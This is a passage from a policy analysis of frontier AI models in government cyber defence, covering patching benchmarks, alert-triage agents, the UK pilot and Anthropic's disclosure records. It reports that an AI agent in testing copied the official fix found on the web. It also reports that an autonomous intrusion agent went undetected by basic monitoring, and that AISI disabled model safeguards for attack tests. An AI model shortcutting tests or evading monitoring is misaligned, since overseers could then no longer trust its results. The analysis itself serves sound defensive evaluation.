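A patch that fails the developers' test can still be useful. Le and colleagues argue that a patch which stops the exploit but breaks part of a feature is worse than none, because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong for the PHP case, where the cruder patch appears to stop the dangerous step, and an agency under attack might reasonably accept it for a week. The argument is much more convincing when a patch blocks one route to the flaw but leaves another open.

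Manual review of patches for the DARPA flaws found both kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws, with working exploits, to two simpler patching agents that used a 2025 model. One agent, Anthropic's general coding tool Claude Code, produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but expert reviewers rejected 20 of them (38%). They rejected 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%). Some patches limited how many times a loop could run but didn't fix the fault that made it endless. Others fixed the place where the program crashed but missed the cause elsewhere, and one introduced a memory leak.

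The more careful contest systems did better, with 16% to 21% of their patches wrong. They tested each patch against several exploits, fuzzed the repaired program or had a model criticise the fix. The organisers also checked submitted patches by hand after the contest, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

Most of the cost of patching with AI comes from checking the patches. Claude Code's attempts to patch all 63 flaws used about $120 of language-model time, and reviewing the results took a person-week. A model that writes patches ten times faster will not speed up repair much if an engineer still has to read each one that closely.

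People also write incomplete patches. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) cites a fix to PyYAML, a widely used Python library, that still let attackers run their own code and needed a second fix. Le and colleagues treat the developers' patch as the standard of correctness, so their results can't show whether a model makes mistakes more often than a maintainer does on a first attempt. Measuring AI's uplift in patching would require that comparison.

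Scores also depend heavily on how the test is set up. When Le and colleagues told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project, the share of its patches that stopped the exploit rose from 72% to 92% for C and C++ programs. For Go programs, giving the model a readable exploit raised that share from 69% to 95%, but the share that passed the developers' test rose only from 42% to 48%. In other runs with web access, an agent looked up the official fix and copied its approach. Buyers therefore need to know what information a product was given before they can judge a claim that it patches 90% of flaws.

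### Reading logs and sorting alerts

Besides finding flaws, defenders have to detect attacks. Analysts in a security operations centre do this by reading logs (the records that computers keep of their activity), sorting alerts and examining suspicious files. A large centre may receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless. An analyst who dismisses a real one may let an attack continue undetected.

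The evidence here is thinner. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), only one detection task is mature enough for everyday use, log parsing, which turns messy records into an orderly form. Spotting anomalies in those records is harder. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a system called LogPrompt has an average F1 score of 0.80 for parsing on eight sets of logs, but no more than 0.45 for spotting anomalies. F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and fall when a system misses cases or raises false alarms. LogPrompt dates from 2024, so current models may well have narrowed the gap.

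*CyberSOCEval* (2025), a set of tests built by Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests AI models on malware reports and threat intelligence. Models that reason at length before answering gained less from doing so on these tests than they do in mathematics and coding. Meta and CrowdStrike suspect that nobody had trained the models to reason about this kind of evidence. If so, the weakness may be easy to correct.

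The most informative test of alert triage is in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network under attack and sampled 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. An AI agent received one alert at a time, searched the network's records for context, then dismissed the alert or passed it to a human. The agent used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

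Tsegai and colleagues tried five common ways of organising the agent's work. The simplest, in which the model made a few searches and then decided, performed best. It dismissed 40% of the attack alerts, compared with 70% for the worst.

The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that an alert was harmless. One agent dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30% when they returned something. Asking the model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one set-up, the review corrected 16 wrong answers but changed 79 right answers to wrong ones.

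Tsegai and colleagues then tested the same model in a new arrangement. One agent proposes a verdict on an alert, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The system requires more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. This version missed 7 of 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, scored almost as well in the same arrangement on part of the sample.

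That last result matters to the case for giving governments frontier models because, in this test, the way the system was organised made a large difference, while the model's size made little. The finding needs repeating elsewhere because the designers had studied the five failures on the same alerts before building their own system. Also, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from noisy scanning of web servers, and only two came from an intruder gaining greater control of a machine. A patient state-backed team would leave fewer and less obvious traces.

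Other tests make the task easier by giving the model preselected evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) evaluates eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on incident analysis and alert triage. Tsegai and colleagues point out that each alert in its triage tasks comes with a selected recording of network traffic, whereas a working analyst has to decide where to look.

### A randomised trial with analysts

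All of these tests measure AI systems working alone. Measuring what AI adds to a human team requires giving it to some analysts and withholding it from others. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) did this for Microsoft with the company's own agent, which sorts suspicious emails reported by employees.

In the trial, 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 emails. A control group of 52 worked unaided. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third group of 59 saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had set it.

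Analysts with the agent caught up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, as happened on the 93 emails in the collection, and that people never look at emails it has cleared. Bono also calculated a pessimistic case in which the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, 80% of its warnings are right and one email in five is malicious. The figure then falls to 3.1 times.

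Most of the gain came from analysts skipping emails. When analysts who knew of the agent read their whole queue, they took about 11% less time than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The accuracy results are more mixed. If the agent is perfect, the F1 score rises from 0.53 to 0.93. If it catches only 80% of malicious emails, the score still rises to 0.77, but that is because there are far fewer false alarms. Out of 100 malicious emails, the agent wrongly clears 20 and the analysts confirm about 70 of the other 80, whereas analysts working without AI caught about 79 of 100. The trial was too small to show whether this loss is real. Having fewer false alarms may be well worth missing some extra malicious emails for a bank flooded with routine fraud, but that is less clear for a ministry that one well-made email could compromise.

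Human review did not reliably catch the agent's errors either. In a test, Bono relabelled some malicious emails as safe. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of them, compared with 17% in the control group. Microsoft concludes that there is little point in having people check emails the agent has cleared. One could equally conclude that a second check should come from someone who has not seen the verdict, as in the arrangement Tsegai and colleagues built.

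The product's seller ran the trial, which covered one task and used 11 malicious emails in total. Its careful design still makes it better evidence than figures on how many teams have adopted AI, which do not measure how accurate those teams' investigations are.

### Why tests of attack are further ahead

In a test of cyberattack skill, the model either retrieves a hidden piece of text from a protected machine or it doesn't. A computer can check the answer at once, so it is easy to compare many models on the same tasks. AISI's 70 graded tasks and its simulated networks work this way, which made it possible to estimate how many months open models lag behind closed ones.

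Defence is harder to score than attack because a good patch has to preserve everything that users rely on, and a good investigation has to reach the right verdict for sound reasons. Many patching tests exist, but most of the 13 benchmarks and sets of vulnerabilities that Le and colleagues surveyed had at least one weakness that could distort the results. Security operations are less well tested. *CyberSOCEval* describes malware analysis and threat-intelligence reasoning as core defensive work that benchmarks cover inadequately.

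Government testers show the same imbalance, with measurements for attack but only proposals for defence. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* sets the institute's measurements of progress in attack beside a post, written with the NCSC, on how AI could help defenders harden systems, detect intrusions and automate the response.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, convened experts from government, industry and universities to discuss AI in cybersecurity. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing generative AI's offensive or defensive capabilities. An agency choosing between two products therefore has no agreed way to compare them, and there is no common scale for judging claims that defenders gain more than attackers. AISI's attack tests are more mature than most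 defensive tests, but they too reflect one institute's choice of tasks.

GAO's experts also described difficulties that appear only when an organisation tries to use the tools: cost, a shortage of staff with AI skills, trouble fitting new tools to old systems, poor or private data, and too little data sharing between organisations. Generative AI also gives attackers a new target. GAO's 16 policy options include larger testing environments, checks on a tool's output before and during use, and human authorisation for consequential actions.

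### From a patch to a protected system

Every patching test described here ends once the patch has been judged. In DARPA's final, the average patch took 45 minutes, which doesn't include the time needed to persuade an owner, such as a hospital, to restart its servers. The share of flaws closed also depends on how many owners install the patches, so the 68% patched is only an upper limit.

The controlled tests also favour software that is easy to repair. DARPA used open-source programs that already had automatic testing, and Le and colleagues included only projects that they could build and test in under half an hour. A benefits system written decades ago may have no usable tests, so its owners cannot run the second of the two standard checks. They have good reason to hesitate before installing a patch, because it could interrupt payments. Only trials inside government, such as the UK's pilot,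 can begin to show whether an agency would install the fix anyway, and how soon.

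## What governments found when they tried the models

Britain has published more than the United States about what happened when its agencies tried frontier models on their own software. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), describes a month-long pilot in which nine government organisations met weekly to look for flaws in government code. GC3, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the teams access to models, let them build their own tools and each week developed whatever had worked best. Specialists from the NCSC and AISI worked with the teams.

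The teams scanned only public code. British departments publish new source code by default, after scrutinising it, so it could go to the companies that run the models with very little further review. Public code was also a sensible place to start because an attacker with a similar model can read it too. But the pilot did not address the hardest question about access, which is whether a department may send private code, such as that of a tax system, to an outside company.

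### Three ways to use a model

One team passed each project's code repository through six AI stages: triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each stage reviewed and challenged the previous one's work. In one case, the agent downgraded a finding after confirming that a backup mechanism was in place. A team member then checked every line, determined whether each flaw was really exposed and dealt with the false alarms.

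Tsegai and colleagues got their best results on security alerts with a similar arrangement, except that their second agent could not see the first one's reasoning. The final human check was therefore more important here.

Another team first ran four conventional scanners, including Gitleaks, which looks for passwords and keys left in code. The scanners produced a ranked list of possible problems. A model used this list as leads when it read the code, which it compared with public catalogues of common software weaknesses. It then tried to combine separate findings into routes an attacker could follow, with a different agent investigating each route. This step is useful because two minor flaws can be dangerous together. For example, a leaked password may be harmless until someone finds a server that accepts it. Finally, the model checked whether each finding was viable.

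A third department wrote five sets of reusable instructions, called Skills, for Anthropic's Claude. The Skills condensed the lessons of an audit of hundreds of the department's services, so that anyone running the model on any repository would make the same checks. The likely drawback is that such instructions direct the model towards the kinds of flaw the audit had already found.

GC3 gives no separate results for the three methods, so the pilot cannot show which one an agency should copy.

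### 407 findings for £13,000

The teams reported 407 findings. The most serious would have let an attacker bypass a login, see private data or run code on a government machine. Some of the findings were new, while others were already known and departments had other protections against them. According to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

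The one flaw that GC3 describes at length was in the automation around a key digital service. The service's team used GitHub Actions, which runs routine jobs when something happens in a code repository. An outsider could trigger one of these jobs and make it run their own commands, because the usual safeguard against unknown contributors did not cover that trigger. The outsider could then have stolen credentials and perhaps tampered with the repository.

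The nine organisations spent £13,000 on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. That is about £32 per finding, or roughly £1,400 per organisation. It excludes the cost of the staff time spent attending the sessions, building the tools, checking the findings and repairing the code. GC3 does not report those hours but, as an illustration, if checking took an hour per finding at £50 an hour, it would have cost about £20,000, more than the tokens.

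The figure also includes findings that departments already knew about. If half of the 407 were already known, each new one would have cost £64 in tokens, which is clearly too little to stop a government from scanning its public code.

More seriously, nobody ran the same repositories through scanners alone, or gave them to people without AI for the same month. GC3 says the models traced flaws from one service to another, which it thinks traditional scanners can't do. That is plausible, but GC3 doesn't report how many findings the model added for the team that started with scanners, which that team could have counted. In DARPA's contest, a comparison with fuzzing reduced the apparent gain from 54 flaws to 22.

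The closest thing to a comparison is a remark by Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) reports that he said models were finding flaws in the UK government that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find. Chichester is well placed to know, but he was giving his impression rather than reporting a measurement.

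The pilot is therefore good evidence that ordinary departments can use these models to find serious flaws in public code cheaply and then fix the worst of them, but it cannot show how much the models improve defence overall.

### The larger totals that followed

GC3 planned a second phase with more departments, more models and closed-source code, which outsiders cannot read. The government has since announced larger totals, but its descriptions of what departments fixed vary:

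| Announcement | Flaws found | Scope | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GC3 case study, June 2026 | 407 | Nine organisations, public code | All critical weaknesses |
| Government press release, 12 October | Over 1,000 | Two pilots | "Identified and addressed" over 1,000 |
| Government spokesperson, 1 December | Over 1,300 | 18 departments | All critical weaknesses |

The October claim is in a Cabinet Office press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The Cabinet Office also calls the flaws "potential" vulnerabilities and says the pilots helped to detect threats, so one pilot may have involved more than scanning code. The December figures come from CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*, a Reuters story that identifies the programme as Project Dromos. In *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI*, a Romanian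 news report, Moise (2026) attributes a more exact count of 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 repositories to documents from the British Parliament.

If the 1,352 include the original 407, later work added 945. None of these accounts states how many flaws were in closed-source code, so they do not show whether the method works there.

"Addressed" may include deciding that a flaw needs no repair, which would reconcile the October claim with the others. Some press reports claimed more than GC3 did. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* opens by reporting that the government had patched hundreds of vulnerabilities. GC3 claims only that departments patched the critical and high-risk ones they judged exploitable, and it does not say how many there were.

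The government is spending another £24 million to extend AI-powered defences to more systems, according to CNA. That is more than 1,800 times what the pilot spent on tokens. Even if the new programme scans far more code, much of the money will presumably go on people and on fitting the tools into existing systems.

The day before the spokesperson's statement, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there were indications that attackers had used AI tools in a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He ordered a review of the government's defences. Scanning code protects against only some kinds of intrusion, so the attack does not show that the pilots failed.

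### A test on private systems

AISI has tried the models on its own private code and cloud systems, which complements the pilot. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of AISI's research platform, which had the same defences as the real platform but no real data. AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

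The institute compared three methods. In the first, a commercial coding agent read the source code and reported what looked unsafe. In the second, an AI agent tried to break in without human help. In the third, a security researcher directed the model, approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand.

Having the model read the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" flaws, but it took the most staff time overall. An experienced engineer found that many of the flaws were less serious than reported or could not be exploited. Some were deliberate design choices, and others were already guarded against elsewhere in the code. Most of the British pilot's work involved reading source code, so it may also have taken considerable staff time.

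The other two methods took longer to prepare but gave clearer results. Both found a mistake in how AISI separated its users from one another, which would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route using less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

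AISI also found that a basic commercial alerting system detected none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it. An organisation with only basic monitoring could therefore miss an intruder who used an AI agent, which makes GC3's report of "no evidence of exploitation" less reassuring.

AISI's test is stronger evidence than the pilot on the value of different methods, because all three methods had the same target. But AISI's staff are specialists in AI and security, so few public bodies could repeat the test as easily. The test also had no group working without AI.

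### Whether the model has to be the best one

GC3 concluded that the structure around a model matters more than the model. Teams got the best results when they gave the model small, tightly defined tasks and had a human expert check anything important. GC3 added that many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well when that structure is well designed.

If so, a government could get much of the benefit without the newest or most restricted model. But a criminal group could also build a good pipeline around an open-weight model, which would shorten the defenders' lead time.

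The pilot itself only weakly supports the conclusion. GC3 does not report running several models on the same code with the same tools, and it credits the finding partly to AISI's research. In AISI's cloud exercise, every model found something worth patching, but the models had different strengths and only the most capable ones combined several flaws into a longer attack. Microsoft also claims that the lasting advantage lies in the system around the model, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026), but Microsoft sells such a system and so has an interest in the claim.

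Success on harder tasks can depend on which model is used. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports AISI's results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the NCSC warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably defeat any well-defended organisation.

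A good model from the previous generation is probably enough for a department to scan a website's code, but for now it needs a model near the frontier to find out whether a skilled intruder could cross its whole network.

This distinction matters to countries that do not build their own leading models. In June 2026 the US government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Infosecurity Magazine asked what this would mean for the hackathons. The US also blocked foreign testing bodies from examining some frontier models. AISI had resumed such tests by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If GC3 is right about code scanning, Britain could continue most of that work during such a ban, but it would lose the best models for testing whole networks.

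### American agencies

CISA got full access to Mythos Preview only in June. By early July it was using Mythos to look for flaws in federal code, according to three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, whose story NDTV ran as *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software*. One of them said CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests other agencies' security, was doing the work. Two said the team had already found a large number of vulnerabilities.

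Reuters could not establish how much code the team had scanned or how serious the flaws were, and CISA did not comment. The report makes it likely that the audit exists, but it does not show that federal systems became safer, because it gives no count of the flaws or record of repairs.

Even less is public about classified systems. *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions reports that Mythos had found flaws in some of these systems during an earlier test. NDTV cites a New York Times report that NSA analysts were impressed. Both reports are about finding flaws, and neither covers repair.

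In October, Jay Gazlay, who leads CISA's work on vulnerabilities, spoke on the record about his team's use of a frontier model on a widely used product (MeriTalk, *CISA Official*). The model turned a fairly minor flaw, which could only disrupt the product, into one that let an attacker run code remotely. This is a single example, but it shows a model helping with triage. Gazlay wants to "see proof" before he tells an agency to act, and a working demonstration gives him that proof.

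CISA is also helping to run Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for vulnerability reports. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes it as a way to check reports and remove duplicates. But Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees under the Trump administration.

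Other departments have only begun to try the models. Tony Brannum, the Agriculture Department's chief information security officer, said in August that the department was starting to pilot "some of the Mythos", according to MeriTalk's *DOT, USDA See Opportunity in New AI Cyber Reality*. He gave no results. At the same event, a Transportation Department AI adviser described using AI agents to catch foreign haulage companies operating outside their permitted zones. Such projects may be worthwhile, but they should not count as evidence that AI improves cyber defence.

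### Microsoft's scanner

American agencies can also try a commercial product. In September 2026 Microsoft offered selected agencies a preview of its code scanner (Phillips, 2026, *Codename MDASH comes to Azure Government*). The scanner uses more than 100 AI agents, running on several models, that each look for one kind of weakness. A second group of agents then argues for and against each finding. The system merges duplicates and, where it can, demonstrates that a flaw is real before giving the security team a ranked list.

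ExecutiveBiz reports that MDASH runs in Azure Government, an isolated cloud service that the US government has approved for sensitive work, so an agency's code stays inside an approved system. This is one way to give a model access to government code that isn't public, a problem the British pilot avoided by using public code.

Microsoft reports that its MDASH scanner scored 96.55 on CyberGym, a benchmark of real-world vulnerabilities. The score does not measure how many flaws the scanner will miss in an agency's 30-year-old payments system, or how many false alarms staff will have to check. ExecutiveBiz reported that civilian and national-security agencies were evaluating the product, and their results would be much better evidence. For now, the preview shows only that agencies can get a scanner of this kind.

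According to MeriTalk's *Microsoft Offers Government Access to AI Security Scanner*, agencies have more code than they can scan in depth, so they start with their most important systems. Microsoft expects a new model to cut the cost of a scan by about half, which it believes could bring agencies closer to checking everything. The British results suggest that scanning costs are a smaller constraint than the time engineers need to judge the findings. More scans would add to that work, unless MDASH's automatic checking spares engineers most of it.

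### Elsewhere

OpenAI says CERT Polska's work on MikroTik routers led to published fixes. The American accounts don't report any. Unlike the British departments, the Polish team was examining a company's product, so it had to rely on the company to fix it.

New Zealand's NCSC has issued guidance for organisations that want to scan their own code with AI. The agency still recommends effective security controls as the best defence while new flaws keep appearing. It was giving advice, not reporting a trial, so the guidance adds no evidence about results.

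### From findings to repairs

GC3's other main conclusion was that "finding isn't the same as fixing". Its teams' agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and careless scans passed the extra work to security staff who were already stretched. Every repair still had to go through the departments' normal process. This conclusion has better support than the one about models, because the teams experienced the problem directly in the pilot and AISI found the same thing in its own exercise.

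Gazlay argues that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored" and wants agencies to concentrate on systems connected to the internet and on flaws known to have been exploited. On that view, Britain's departments were right to begin with the critical weaknesses, and leaving many minor ones unrepaired is not necessarily a failure. He also points out that attackers still get into critical infrastructure every day with familiar methods, and he recommends better identity checks and divided networks to defend against them.

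However, the models make it riskier to ignore minor flaws. Gazlay's own team used a model to make a minor flaw dangerous, and the model in AISI's exercise combined five steps to reach other users' data. An agency that sets a flaw aside today may have to reconsider it when a better model appears.

Governments can also speed up repairs by improving the repair process. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in October that Britain's central vulnerability-monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, Infosecurity Magazine reported. He did not credit frontier models for this. Both figures are well within a lead time of four to ten months, so the improvement matters most for flaws that attackers already know about. Even eight days may be too long for those flaws, since the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

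Faster patching also carries risks. In November 2026 an internal communications system at the NSA failed, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the failure to the agency's patching of a vulnerability that researchers had found with heavy use of AI. Mother Jones describes it as the only one of that week's many outages that anyone had explicitly and publicly tied to AI.

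## What disclosure records show about getting flaws fixed

A department that scans its own website can tell its own developers to fix the flaws the model finds. But governments also depend on software that other people write, and whoever finds a flaw in that software has to persuade someone else to fix it. Project Glasswing provides the most detailed public record of this process. Besides giving Mythos Preview to partners, Anthropic has used it to scan open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of these projects. Anthropic publishes running totals of what happened to the flaws it found.

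### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May 2026, after scanning more than 1,000 projects. Mythos Preview had flagged an estimated 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, then tried to reproduce 1,752 of those 6,202 flaws and reassessed their severity.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
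|---|---|
| Estimated by the model, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Examined by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 (90.6% of those examined) |
| Real and high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those examined) |

About one in ten of the examined flaws was false, and more than a third were either false or less serious than the model had estimated. Anthropic applied the 62.4% confirmation rate to all 6,202 flaws and concluded that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 real high or critical ones. This estimate is reasonable if the unexamined flaws resemble the examined ones, but too high if the firms examined the clearest cases first.

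By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14%. The 530 include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked at the maintainers' request, so they are not simply a subset of the 1,094 confirmed flaws. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

For flaws of all severities combined, the share known to be patched was lower, at 6%. Coopersmith (2026) reported in a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97.

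Anthropic's 14% counts patches that maintainers had written, whether or not anyone had installed them, so the share that protected anyone's systems by May must have been smaller. The earlier illustration of slow defenders also used 14%, but for patches that had been both written and installed.

### Three reasons for the low count

Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched so few flaws. First, most of the reports were recent. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and it expected many more patches within that time. Second, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic uses Claude to look for these fixes and probably misses some. Third, the maintainers were overloaded. They were already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down so that they had time to design patches.

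Anthropic also stated that a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it would leave out the slowest repairs in a programme only a few months old.

Later figures make it possible to test the first reason. Anthropic (2026) updated its public totals on 2 November:

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
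|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over five months, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a patch tripled because maintainers received about 3,500 new reports and released about 530 patches.

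Every flaw reported by 22 May was more than five months old by November, well past the 90 days. Even if all 629 patches were for those first 1,596 flaws, maintainers had patched only 39% of them. The real share is probably lower, since some patches must have been for newer reports. So the programme's recent start explains only part of the low count in May.

This calculation is less certain because Anthropic may still be missing quiet fixes, and some of the 1,596 reports may have been duplicates. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the total number of reports fell from October to November because the company removed many duplicates of its own findings before the November update.

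Not every unpatched report describes a dangerous flaw. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some of them are false. Others describe real flaws that a maintainer has decided not to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the affected code. Anthropic counts these as true positives in its latest accuracy figure of 94.2%, which covers the 6,376 findings that outside firms have reviewed.

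Part of the overload that Anthropic gave as its third reason is a backlog of flaws not yet reported to maintainers. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers by that route. That left up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws waiting, although some will turn out to be already known. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report.

Maintainers are also slow to patch flaws after a report arrives. They had replied to 3,635 reports by November, but at least 3,000 of the flaws in those reports had no known patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy provides for taking a report to an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not answer within 15 days. It has no equivalent remedy when a maintainer answers but has no time to write the patch.

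### Disputes over the figures

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a cryptographic hash. Anthropic adds the status and severity after it tells the maintainer about the flaw, and the project's name after the disclosure period ends.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck compared the ledger with Anthropic's claims. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and exploits, so it has a commercial interest in showing that customers need help deciding which flaws matter, but its counts come from public records. In September 2026, the ledger listed as fixed 202 of the 26,153 flaws Anthropic claimed to have found. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws at the same time.

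Garrity suspects that Anthropic compiled the ledger with AI and reviewed it too little. Anthropic's delay in publishing details explains why its lists of public advisories are shorter than its totals, and may also explain some of the difference in patch counts. By either count, maintainers had patched less than 2% of everything the models had flagged, but this is a poor measure of the maintainers' work because Anthropic had not yet told them about most of the findings. A count of 202 patches would be about 9% of the roughly 2,300 flaws that the ledger showed as reported or fixed.

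The comparison of severity ratings is more useful to a government. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude put 91.5% at high or critical, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Maintainers have some reason to play down flaws in their own work, but they usually have better information than a model about how people use it, and Anthropic's policy is generally to accept their rating. An agency that relied on Claude's ratings alone would prioritise nearly twice as many flaws as one that relied on the maintainers' ratings.

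Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings are real, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic withdraws an entry even when someone else has already reported the flaw or when it edits the description, which creates a new hash. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, has more direct evidence. Of the five vulnerabilities Mythos Preview reported in curl, one was real, one was an ordinary bug and three were false. But five reports are a small sample, and other projects may have fared better.

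Delay also creates risk. VulnCheck found 18 flaws that someone had already patched before Anthropic reported them. Those cases did defenders no harm, but an attacker could also find a flaw while it waits to be reported. In June, when the totals were smaller, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report everything at its existing pace. At the average pace from May to November, reporting the remaining candidates would take more than four years. Both estimates are too long because they assume that every candidate deserves a report, but the backlog is growing.

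The security specialist Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2017 study of rediscovery, was more sceptical still. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that almost none had patches. He said something about the data was "fishy" and that Anthropic should have released details instead of asking for trust. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, but he gave no evidence in the post, and AISI's tests on simulated attacks had found a significant improvement.

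His complaint about secrecy was stronger in June than it is now. At that time the ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws, and Anthropic had not updated it for nearly three weeks. By November it listed many more, including a critical flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. That flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine. Outsiders still cannot examine most of the unreported candidates. They also cannot check the claim by Glasswing's partners that they had found more than ten thousand high or critical flaws in their own software by May.

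### When the finder can also make the repair

Repairs go much faster when an organisation finds flaws in its own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and it didn't have to persuade anyone else to make the repairs. Firefox is open source, so being open source does not by itself slow repairs.

Customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests patches, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch, or about 100 a day. Between May and November, open-source maintainers patched about three Anthropic-reported flaws a day. Opus 4.7 was generally available, and Anthropic considers it weaker than Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting the most sophisticated flaws. Anthropic attributes the faster repairs largely to companies fixing their own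 code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

The two rates are not strictly comparable. Anthropic, which sells the product, did not publish how many flaws the customers had found, how serious the flaws were or how many companies took part. Adding a missing check to one web form counts as one patch, and so does a difficult repair to an encryption library. Some of the patches may also be faulty, as many of Opus 4.7's were in the tests by Le and colleagues.

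Even so, the difference is large enough to affect policy. Far more flaws were fixed after people who could change the code used a weaker public model than after a restricted model's findings were sent to strangers. A government that wants flaws fixed should therefore establish who can change the code before it chooses a model.

### Code that governments own and code that they buy

Governments own some of their software, such as systems for paying benefits or collecting taxes. Giving an agency a model can lead directly to repairs in this code, as it did in the British pilot. The agency still needs developers who understand the system, and some government code is so old that few people do.

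Governments buy most of their other software. An agency that finds a flaw in its office software, routers or databases normally has to report it to the supplier and wait for a patch, as CERT Polska did with MikroTik. For bought software, giving a capable model to the supplier may therefore protect government more than giving it to the agency. A single fix from the supplier can protect every department that uses the product, as well as hospitals and companies.

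Glasswing has been moving in this direction. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced that about 150 more organisations would join, all of which had to meet security requirements. Many supply code that other organisations, including governments, rely on. Anthropic also promised to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying patches, and reported that many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches.

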